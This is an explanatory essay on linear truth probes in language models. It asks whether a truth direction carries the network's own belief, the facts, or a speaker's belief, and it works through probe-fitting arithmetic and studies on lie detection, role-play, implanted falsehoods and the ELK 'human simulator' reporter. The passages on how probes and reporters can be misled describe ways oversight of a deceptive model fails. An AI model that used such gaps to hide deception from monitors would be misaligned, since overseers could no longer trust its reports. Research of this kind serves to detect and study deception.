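# What truth directions in language models represent: the network's belief, the facts, or a speaker's belief

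## Truth directions and three readings of what they carry

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal state along which true statements separate from false ones. Researchers find one by running labelled sentences through the model, recording its internal activations, and fitting a simple classifier to them. The classifier often works on topics absent from its training data, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found much the same structure in Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models. Much of this work aims to detect lies. If a model outputs a falsehood while its internal state marks the sentence as false, a classifier trained on that state would catch it.

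Whether that can work depends on what the direction carries. It could carry the network's own estimate of what is true, the judgment of an outside source such as the people who labelled the sentences, or the beliefs of the author or character behind the text. In the last case, the direction would mark flat-earth claims as true when the model plays a flat-earther. Even high classifier accuracy on ordinary true and false sentences doesn't tell us which reading is right, as some simple arithmetic shows.

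### How a truth direction is fitted

A language model is a network of trained weights that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its layers run in sequence, and each computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In LLaMA3-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so an activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Bürger and colleagues give the model one statement at a time and record the layer 12 activation for the final token, because the activations of true and false statements are furthest apart at that layer.

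The choice of the final token goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which copied activations from a run on a true sentence into a run on a false one and found that replacing the activations at the end of the statement shifted the model's verdict. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) questions this choice, pointing out that "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until the word "Latvia", and that a signal at that word is not guaranteed to last until the full stop.

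A linear probe turns an activation x into a score by a weighted sum:

score(x) = θ·x + β

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each entry of the activation x, and β is a constant that puts the dividing line at a score of zero. A positive score counts as "true". Since θ has as many entries as x, it is also a direction in the same space, called the truth direction. Researchers named it for how they found it, so the name doesn't establish what it represents.

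The simplest way to get θ is the difference of means, which is the average activation of the true sentences minus the average activation of the false ones. Suppose activations had only two entries, and that "The city of Paris is in France" gave (3, 1), "The city of Paris is in Spain" gave (1, 1), "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" gave (3, 5) and "The city of Tokyo is in Poland" gave (1, 5). The true sentences average (3, 3) and the false ones (1, 3), so θ = (2, 0). The second entry depends only on the city and has the same average in both groups, so it is zero in θ. If β is set so that the midpoint between the two averages scores zero, both true sentences score +2 and both false ones −2.

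Logistic regression is the other common method. It converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives the estimated probability p that the sentence is true, and picks the weights that make the human labels as probable as possible. Marks and Tegmark show that when another feature overlaps with truth in activation space, logistic regression tilts its direction away from that feature, whereas the difference of means does not. When the true and false activations form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, logistic regression gives the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the clouds' covariance matrix, which corrects for their shape.

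Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which, unlike both of these methods, needs no labels. It uses contrast pairs, which are either the same question completed with two opposite answers or a statement and its negation. It looks for a direction that gives the two members of each pair probabilities that sum to one, and it penalizes the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to everything. A person still has to decide afterwards which end of the direction means "true".

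Researchers can also steer a model with a direction by adding θ to the activations while the model is running and watching how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark scaled θ so that adding it would raise the average false statement's score to that of the average true one, then checked whether the model would label wrong Spanish translations TRUE. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) similarly adds a difference-of-means vector to flip a model's answer between TRUE and FALSE. Successful steering shows that later layers use something that lies along the direction, but not what that something is.

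### The three readings, stated exactly

On the credence reading, a statement's score rises with the network's credence in it, meaning how strongly the network's own training supports the statement, regardless of who makes it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write this as P(φ | K), the probability of a statement φ given the network's internal knowledge K. A statement is true for the network if this probability passes a threshold, false if the probability of its negation passes one, and neither if both fall short. If the network has learned something wrongly, the wrong statement should score as true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) offers this reading as an explanation of why probes fitted to textbook facts generalise badly to a model's own answers, since the probes may be tracking the model's internal belief, which can differ from what is correct. It also reports that the probe signal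 predicts whether a model will retract an answer.

On the reference reading, the score is higher for statements that are true according to some source outside the text. The source might be the people who wrote the labels, experts, or common opinion, and these do not always agree. Even simple sentences about cities depend on a source. Marks and Tegmark's examples include "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", which is labelled true based on a geographical database but would be labelled false based on an atlas published in Moscow. They say they do not try to distinguish true statements from widely believed ones or from those that educated people believe. The source can also be a novel. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) separates agreement with world knowledge from agreement with a context, which may be fictional.

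An activation can only carry what the network has computed, so a probe can't find a source's verdict if no information about it ever reached the network. The reference reading is therefore defensible only as the claim that the network has learned what the source tends to hold, and that the direction tracks this learned model of the source. This differs from the credence reading only where the network's own estimate does not match its model of the source.

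On the speaker reading, the score rises with how firmly the speaker believes the statement, as far as the network can infer this from the text. The speaker is whoever the text presents as making the statement, whether an author, a quoted person, or a character the model is playing. Liars assert things they don't believe, and people can hold beliefs they never state. For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts in which a character privately believes a falsehood ("Nora believes 7×6=13") and may or may not voice it.

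Sentences with no named speaker are awkward for the speaker reading. If writing a sentence were enough to count as believing it, "The city of Paris is in Spain" would be endorsed as strongly as "The city of Paris is in France", and a direction that tracked endorsement could not separate them. The speaker reading therefore has to assume a default speaker, presumably an ordinary competent writer, who believes that Paris is in France, not Spain. This assumption is plausible, but the credence reading does not need it.

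The score is not a probability under any of the three readings. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that probes of this kind output a distance from a dividing surface, and that squashing the distance into the range from 0 to 1 does not calibrate it. A value of 0.5 might mean that the network's training did not settle whether the statement is true, or only that the probe does not work on that kind of sentence. The readings therefore predict only which statements score higher than others.

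### Why ordinary sentences cannot tell them apart

"The city of Paris is in France" counts as true under all three readings, since the network's training overwhelmingly supports it, it matches every atlas, and anyone likely to write it would believe it, while "The city of Paris is in Spain" counts as false under all three. Builders of probe datasets choose such sentences on purpose because the model has almost certainly learned whether they are true. Marks and Tegmark restrict their main datasets to simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous claims, which was sensible for their question but excludes every sentence on which the readings would differ. Von Klinski and colleagues criticize the field more generally because its training sets do not separate what the default assistant character believes from what any other active persona believes, so it is unclear which of the two a probe follows.

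The entanglement may begin during training, before anyone fits a probe. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy network on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The network learned to separate true from false along a line because this improved its predictions of later text. One reason true statements might cluster in real text is that reliable authors write many of them in a row. A direction learned this way could represent that a statement is true or that its author is usually right, so this account fits the speaker reading about as well as the credence reading.

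The readings make different predictions for less ordinary material. The table lists their predictions for five cases, with the reference reading split between expert judgment and present-day common opinion. All the predictions except those for the Bissau case are for a network that has learned the relevant facts correctly.

| Statement and setting | Network's credence | Facts as experts judge them | Facts as common opinion has them | Speaker's belief |
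|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France", no named speaker | True | True | True | True |
| Aristotle asserts that the Sun orbits the Earth | False | False | False | True |
| "The city of Bissau is in Congo", no named speaker, in a network that has learned this wrongly | True | False, if the network has learned the experts' verdict | False, or no clear verdict | True, since the network would attribute its own error to a competent writer |
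| "Bats are blind", on an ordinary web page | False | False | True | True, if the writer shares the popular error |
| A habitual liar says that water boils at 100°C at sea level | True | True | True | False |

The Aristotle case isolates the speaker's belief, but it doesn't separate the network's credence from the experts' verdict, since the network gives the claim low credence and the experts reject it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) built their experiments on historical figures around this kind of case in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*

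*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests the case of a wrongly learned fact by implanting false claims in a model, either through further training or through the prompt, and then applying a probe fitted to general knowledge. The implanted falsehoods came to resemble known truths more than known falsehoods. This is evidence against the view that the direction carries the facts themselves, since the facts had not changed. It does not establish the credence reading, because training a network on documents that assert a claim also teaches it that people who write documents believe the claim. The effect of the prompt alone is even harder to reconcile with the credence reading, because a prompt leaves the trained weights unchanged.

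The bats case shows why "the facts" is too vague to test. A probe that scores the sentence as false could be tracking what zoologists believe or the network's own credence, and one that scores it as true could be tracking popular opinion or a mistaken writer's belief.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests the case of a lying speaker by placing true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person making claims about the world. It measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect reversal. Probes fitted to ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55. A probe that followed only the network's credence should have scored near 1, and one that followed only the speaker's belief should have scored near 0. A mixture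 of the two might produce the score observed.

### A toy example with two features

The following model is illustrative and simpler than any real network. Suppose an activation is the sum of two parts:

activation = b·u + s·v

The number b is +1 if the network represents the statement as true and −1 if it represents it as false. The number s is +1 if the speaker endorses the statement and −1 if the speaker rejects it. The arrows u and v are perpendicular, so the network stores b and s separately and, in principle, without interference.

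Now fit a probe on ordinary sentences, where b and s always agree. Every true sentence has the activation u + v and every false one has −u − v. The difference of means is 2(u + v), so the truth direction points along u + v. Taking the score as the product with u + v, and using the fact that u·v = 0, gives

score = b|u|² + s|v|²

where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two arrows. Let |u| = 1 and compare a network in which endorsement leaves a faint trace, |v| = 0.5, with one in which it leaves a strong trace, |v| = 1.5.

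| Kind of statement | b | s | Score, v of length 0.5 | Score, v of length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth the speaker believes | +1 | +1 | +1.25 | +3.25 |
| Truth the speaker rejects | +1 | −1 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| Falsehood the speaker believes | −1 | +1 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| Falsehood nobody believes | −1 | −1 | −1.25 | −3.25 |

The training data contain only the top and bottom rows, and both probes classify those perfectly. The probes differ on the middle rows. With the faint trace, a falsehood the speaker believes scores −0.75, compared with −1.25 for one nobody believes, so it is still classified as false. With the strong trace, it scores +1.25 and is classified as true. If the two arrows were equally long, both middle rows would score exactly zero, and a probe tested on a habitual liar's statements would do no better than chance.

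Such shifts can be compared on the scale Sturgeon and colleagues use, where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. On that scale, the believed falsehood in the toy model scores |v|²/(|u|² + |v|²), which is 0.2 for the faint trace and about 0.69 for the strong one. A small upward shift in a real probe is therefore compatible with a direction that mostly carries credence but also some endorsement.

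Most of the usual remedies don't solve this problem. Adding more sentences of the same kind doesn't change the two averages. Testing on new topics doesn't help if truth and endorsement still agree there. Logistic regression also finds u + v, because the data don't favor any other mixture. Steering doesn't separate the two directions either. Adding a multiple of u + v to an activation changes both components at once, so the model's TRUE/FALSE answer would flip whether its later layers used u, v, or both.

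Breaking the agreement between truth and endorsement does help. Suppose the training set contains all four rows in equal numbers, labelled by truth. Among the true sentences, endorsement is +1 as often as −1 and averages out, so the mean is u. Among the false ones, the mean is −u. The difference of means points along u alone, and the speaker's opinion has no effect on the score. Labelling the same sentences by endorsement gives v instead.

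Partial mixing is not always enough. If truth and endorsement agree in three quarters of the sentences, the difference of means points along u + 0.5v, and with the strong trace a believed falsehood still scores slightly above zero. Logistic regression does better on such data. In this noise-free toy example, it would recover u with only a few conflicting sentences of each kind. Its advantage is smaller on real activations because they are noisy.

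### The same arithmetic in real networks

Something very close to this has already happened with grammar in the place of endorsement. An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell, fitted only to affirmative statements, failed on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Spain". Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with a model of the same form:

activation = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. If every training sentence is affirmative, p is constant and the fitted direction is a blend of t_G and t_P, which separates true from false well in affirmative statements and badly in negated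 ones. Fitting on both kinds of sentence separates t_G from t_P. The AUROC along t_G is then close to 1 for both kinds, while along t_P it is close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The method is still in use, for example in *Social Priors* (2026), which fits the same model and then scores negated versions of its claims as a check, expecting their order to reverse.

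Polarity was an easy confound to catch because the word "not" is visible in the text. Endorsement has no such marker, and there are other possible confounds. Von Klinski and colleagues name the probability of the text and its compliance with an instruction, both of which correlate with truth in common training data. Marks and Tegmark had dealt with probability as the toy example recommends, by including sentences for which truth and probability are negatively correlated. True city sentences without negation tend to be probable text, but the correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 among negated city sentences and −0.89 among negated Spanish translations.

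There is also little reason to expect that better fitting will lead to one privileged direction. Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations for city sentences and could still separate true from false along a remaining direction specific to cities. Ying and colleagues extracted several mutually perpendicular directions, each of which separated true from false across all their domains. They also found that a probe fitted to all their datasets together, including the pretended liar's, did well on every one. So a direction that fits all the cases exists, but fitting to the ordinary datasets did not find it. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns more generally that a probe can learn its task without revealing what the representation encodes.

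Only data in which truth and endorsement vary independently can separate the credence reading from the speaker reading. Separating the reference reading too requires the experts' verdict to vary independently of the network's credence. Few designs do both. Sturgeon and colleagues compare falsehoods that a historical figure would have accepted with falsehoods on the same topics that he would have rejected, which varies endorsement while truth stays fixed. Von Klinski and colleagues keep only questions on which the default assistant's answer matches the accepted facts, to be sure the model knows the facts it contradicts in character. Their test can therefore show that a probe follows a persona, but it can't separate the network's credence from the experts' verdict, because the two agree on every question.

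## The view that the direction carries the network's own estimate of truth

The credence reading is that a language model has its own estimate of what is true and that the truth direction carries this estimate. Training rewards predicting the next word of human text even when the sentence is false, so a network could in principle track only who says what and have no estimate of its own. The basic argument for the credence reading is that writers describe the same world but mostly make different mistakes, so a network that has stored the usual answer to "The city of Riga is in" will predict most writers well, including ones whose text it never trained on.

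Burns, Ye and colleagues developed an early experimental version of this view in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that ordinary training can lead a network to represent truth because truth is useful for so many tasks, even though the same training sometimes produces false output. A network trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may make errors the raters can't catch. In both cases, the network's internal estimate of truth could be more accurate than its output. They wanted to find this estimate without labels, because human labels are least reliable on the questions where people can't check the model.

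### How contrast-consistent search works

Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one version with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No", run both through the network, and record the activation at the last token of each. A linear probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, called p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

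The two activations also differ simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only the last word would give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 on every question and look perfectly consistent. To prevent this, the researchers subtract the average activation of all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This leaves only the differences that vary from question to question.

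The fitting procedure then adjusts the probe's weights to minimize a loss with two terms for each pair:

consistency term = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence term = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The total loss is the sum of the consistency and confidence terms, averaged over all pairs. The confidence term is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is near zero, so it penalizes the trivial solution of giving 0.5 to everything. Giving 0 to everything would minimize the confidence term, but the consistency term penalizes that.

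| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever option gave the higher accuracy on each test set, which slightly inflates their results. They also sketched a way to decide without labeled data. If two statements land on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so the sentence that joins them with "and" must be false too. The side where that sentence lands is the false side.

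They tested the method on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, answering yes/no questions and choosing the right ending for a story. Averaged over five of the models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the same models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. The average excludes the sixth model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets. The probe also transferred between tasks, averaging 71.8% on the other datasets when fitted only to Amazon reviews.

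Another test used DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words, and put the candidate answer in the middle of the prompt, so that the model's output at the final token carried little information about it. The probe was 93.7% accurate on Amazon reviews, against 71.6% for the model's outputs. This is decent evidence that the activations hold information the outputs don't, but weaker evidence about truth in general, since whether a review is positive depends on the text in the prompt.

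### Prompts built to mislead the model

The credence reading predicts that a model can be pushed into wrong answers without changing its internal estimate. To test this, Burns and colleagues put seven questions with absurd answers at the start of each prompt. One answer named Abraham Lincoln as president in 1955, and another placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. In the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

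This result is weaker than it looks, because the prefix substantially lowered the accuracy of only one of the six models, UnifiedQA. The other five changed by about three points or less, and GPT-J's direct answers improved from 56.0% to 59.2%. The researchers also noted that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the format was unfamiliar, not because it was imitating falsehoods. They did find some signs of imitation, such as numbers among UnifiedQA's most likely outputs after a prefix that contained several numerical answers.

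The result also depended on which activations the probe used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The robust result came from the encoder. For a probe fitted to the decoder, the prefix cut accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for the direct answers. Most of today's language models have no separate encoder. GPT-J, the only model of the six with the same basic design as today's chat models, gave one of the weakest results, with 61.7% accuracy for the probe and 78.1% for logistic regression.

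The experiment shows that one model's early processing can survive a distraction that harms its answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't test a model with a reason to lie or a character to play, and said a set-up with active deception would be a good stress test. They also said that, for the method to succeed, the network must actually evaluate the truth of the input while reading it, not merely be able to. A later proof that arbitrary features can minimize the same loss weakened the case that consistency singles out truth.

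### One direction for many topics

A year later, Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model has a single representation of truth for very different sentences. They used labelled data and larger models, the 7-billion, 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They fitted probes to narrow sets of statements, such as which city is in which country or which of two numbers is larger, and tested them on all the other sets. In the two larger models, every probe fitted to comparisons like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites exceeded 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The number and vocabulary statements have almost nothing in common except that some of them are true.

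The transfer depended on model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they were the same. Within the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposed in the early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers represent something cruder, such as how closely two words are associated, which goes with truth in statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in statements like "Paris is not in France".

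In their steering test on Spanish translations, the researchers gave the model two statements marked TRUE or FALSE and a third to mark, and added or subtracted the truth direction at the end of the third. They measured the effect as a fraction of the gap between true and false statements without steering. For example, if the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages +0.4 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, the gap is 1.0, and raising the false ones to +0.25 closes 0.85 of it. A value of 1 means that steering makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

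| Direction fitted to | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City statements and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Probable and improbable text, not about facts | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

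The methods fitted to city statements all classified the Spanish sentences about equally well, but the difference of means steered the 13-billion-parameter model much better than the others. A direction can therefore classify statements well even if the rest of the network barely uses it.

The last row is hard to explain on the credence reading. This direction came from text whose final word was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely, so it had nothing to do with truth. As a classifier, it did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets. It still closed more than half of the gap in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish set, and they leave the strength of this baseline as an open question. Steering on negated translations, where the correlation is strongly negative, would have been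 a harder test.

The paper's introduction states the goal as finding out whether a model believes a statement, but the paper defines truth as factuality, meaning whether the statement is in fact true. For simple sentences about cities, the model's belief and the fact coincide. The paper names "commonly believed" and "verifiable" as other properties the direction might carry.

### What later experiments kept and what they weakened

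The claim that truth directions come from training has held up well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* fitted four kinds of probe to Llama-3.1-8B on sentences about animal classes, and to a copy of the model with random weights. All four probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the trained model, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on the random copy. So a probe can't find a truth direction in arbitrary activations, at least with this much data, though the control doesn't show whether the trained model's direction represents the network's own belief, the facts, or a speaker's belief.

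Consistency across negation depended on the model. The same study fitted probes to affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones about the same six topics. With success defined as any AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and five in Llama-3.1-70B, and succeeded on all six only in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Earlier critics had blamed the probes for such failures, but the study attributes them to the networks, because simple and complex probes did about equally well on the stronger models. This fits the pattern in LLaMA-2, where larger models had more general directions. On the credence reading, a weak model may therefore have several local estimates of truth, one per topic or sentence type, instead of a single general one.

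Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) posed a more serious challenge in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B to yes/no questions, then replayed conversations to the model, including one in which it ends up describing itself as a god. Scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores on questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so that the wrong answers scored as factual.

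A defender of the credence reading can say that a reader may reasonably revise an opinion during a conversation. That would be a fair reply if the conversations contained evidence, but a script written by another model is hardly evidence that Gemma is a god, and it can't change what the network's training supports. The direction's stability on the science questions does favor the reading, since it suggests that much of what the direction carries doesn't depend on the model's assigned role.

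### True sentences tend to occur beside true ones

None of these experiments explains why learning to predict text would produce a truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that it arises because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, and false statements near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

They looked for this pattern in a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked how certain each reported event was. About 2.1% of the 71,274 events with a definite label counted as "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

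This support is weaker than it appears. In this style of annotation, "certain-false" describes an event that the article presents as not having happened. An entirely accurate article can contain such an event, as in "The strike did not go ahead." The figures show that denials cluster by article, whereas the hypothesis depends on false assertions clustering. They very plausibly do, since conspiracy sites make many more of them than encyclopedias, but the news corpus doesn't measure this.

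### What the toy network learned, and in what order

To test whether co-occurrence is enough, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which only the facts could reveal whether a statement was true. Each text has four tokens, made up of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". There are 512 subjects, each with one correct attribute out of 512. With probability ρ, the program gives both subjects their correct attributes, and otherwise it draws both attributes at random. In the main experiments ρ was 0.99, so about one text in a hundred had randomly drawn attributes.

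The benefit of detecting the unreliable texts is easy to calculate. When there are many attributes, a network that has memorized the facts and can also tell which kind of text it is reading saves, on the last token,

−ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ) bits

compared with one that has only memorized the facts. This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Memorizing an attribute is worth far more, since guessing among 512 options costs 9 bits.

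The network learned in the order one would expect from these numbers. Within the first 1,000 training batches it had memorized the facts, and it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in texts that began with a falsehood, where that prediction was almost always wrong. It showed no linear separation between true and false until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when the separation appeared abruptly. At about the same time, the network became less confident on false texts. Memorization also had to come first because the network can't detect that an attribute is wrong before it has stored the right one.

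The network learns to store a subject and its correct attribute as roughly opposite vectors along a main axis, and its attention layer adds them together. The two vectors nearly cancel when the pair is true but leave a remainder when it is false. Normalization then rescales the sum to a fixed length, which turns this difference in size into a difference in position.

For instance, suppose every activation includes a fixed part of length 1, and a false pair adds a perpendicular remainder of length √3. The total length is then 1 for a true pair and √(1 + 3) = 2 for a false one. Dividing each activation by its length leaves the fixed part at 1 for a true pair but shrinks it to 0.5 for a false one, so a linear probe that reads only this part can separate true pairs from false ones. The same rescaling makes the network's next prediction sharper after a true pair and flatter after a false one.

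This mechanism is the best argument for the credence reading, because the signal comes from comparing the text with the network's memory. "True" in the toy language means the attribute that occurs most often with a subject in training. If the data had paired France with Rome most of the time, the network would have marked that pairing as true.

In a simplified version with fixed attention, the direction emerged even when every training text was true (ρ = 1), so there was no unreliable source to detect. That would make the direction a by-product of looking up facts. But networks that learned their own attention came to ignore the first pair, and in them the direction emerged only if at least a few texts were false.

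Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers on pairs of English sentences making factual claims, with both sentences in a pair true or both false. These models also memorized first and separated true from false later. In the pretrained model Llama 3 8B, the correct answer in a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again, even after false context.

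They also followed Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. The sequence was blurrier there:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The probe improved while the network was still memorizing, perhaps because a real model is continually trained on new facts. In Pythia, normalization did not create the separation, which built up gradually over many layers. So the toy model shows one way a truth direction can arise, and Ravfogel and colleagues state that it may arise differently in real networks.

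### A worked example with two sources

To illustrate the incentive, suppose that half of all texts come from a reliable source, whose statements are true 95% of the time, and half from an unreliable one, whose statements are true 50% of the time. Before the network reads any of a text, the chance that a statement in it is true is 72.5%, the average of the two rates.

Now the first statement turns out to be true. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the source is the reliable one is

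(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.725 ≈ 0.66

and the chance that the next statement is true is 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79. If the first statement is false instead, the chance that the source is reliable drops to 0.025 / 0.275 ≈ 0.09, and the next statement is true with probability 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.91 × 0.5 ≈ 0.54.

A network that can tell whether the first statement is true should therefore move its forecast for the second from 0.725 to either 0.79 or 0.54, while one that can't has to stay at 0.725. This improvement requires an estimate of the facts, which the credence reading also requires. But the estimate helps only because it is evidence about the source. The table shows this more clearly by following the two quantities through longer texts.

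| Statements so far | Latest statement | Chance that the source is reliable | Chance that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| One true | True | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| One false | False | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Five true | True | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Five true, then one false | False | 0.71 | 0.82 |

### The objection that training rewards a model of the speaker as well

The main objection to the credence reading uses the same arithmetic. Each forecast in the last column depends on the past only through the value in the column before it. Once the network has estimated how reliable the source is, storing whether the last statement was true would not improve its forecasts. A probe fitted to true and false sentences could therefore be detecting the source's reliability.

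The toy experiments can't rule this out. In the artificial language, a text is either all correct or all random, and a random attribute is correct by chance only one time in 512. For a pair, matching memory is therefore almost the same property as appearing in a text from the truthful generator, so a probe can't separate the two. The Pythia probe was even less able to separate them, because its labels recorded whether the preceding context was true.

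The objection is also stronger for real speakers than for the toy language, because real speakers' errors follow a pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a text that calls the moon landing a hoax and then says that the Earth is flat. If the network knows the first claim is false, it can expect more falsehoods, but there are countless false things to say about the Earth, and "flat" is likely only because people who deny the moon landing sometimes believe it. To predict that word, the network needs to represent what this kind of speaker believes. In the toy language, false attributes are uniformly random, so there is nothing to learn about an unreliable speaker except that they are unreliable. Ravfogel and colleagues concede that real falsehoods have their own distribution. The persona hypothesis, on which models learn to imitate clusters of similar speakers, starts from this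 point.

Defenders of the credence reading can reply that a network needs stored facts to estimate a speaker's reliability, because it has to compare the speaker's statements with something. Style can give a hint, since encyclopedias and rants sound different, but the artificial language had no style, and the network still learned to separate true from false. The network also needs the facts to predict the next word. If the source looks reliable and the text reads "Churchill's nationality is", the network can use that reliability only if it has stored "British". On this account, the network's estimate of the speaker depends on its estimate of the facts, and both are worth keeping.

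The network's credence and the source's reliability would differ in the last row of the table, where a false statement follows five true ones. A direction that carries the network's credence should score that statement about as low as a false statement standing alone. A direction that carries the source's reliability should score it higher than a single true statement with nothing before it, because the reliability is 0.71 in the first case and 0.66 in the second. A direction that carries a mixture of the two would give a score in between.

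This defense supports the narrower claim that a capable network computes an estimate of the facts. A probe may still read the network's judgment of the speaker, which the network builds from that estimate.

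## The view that the direction carries the facts as some source judges them

To fit a truth probe with labels, a person first decides which sentences are true, and the fitting procedure then adjusts the probe to reproduce those judgments. A language model learns by predicting what people write, so it probably holds a lot of information about which sentences such a person would call true. On this view, the probe finds that information.

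### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an early statement of the problem that does not involve linear probes. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out whichever actions lead to footage they like.

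Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor's computation must contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully in the others.

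"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and reports what a person would conclude from them.

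The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two reporters' answers in the organisation's vault example. When the diamond is there and the camera works, both answer "yes". When the diamond is gone but the camera shows it in place, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

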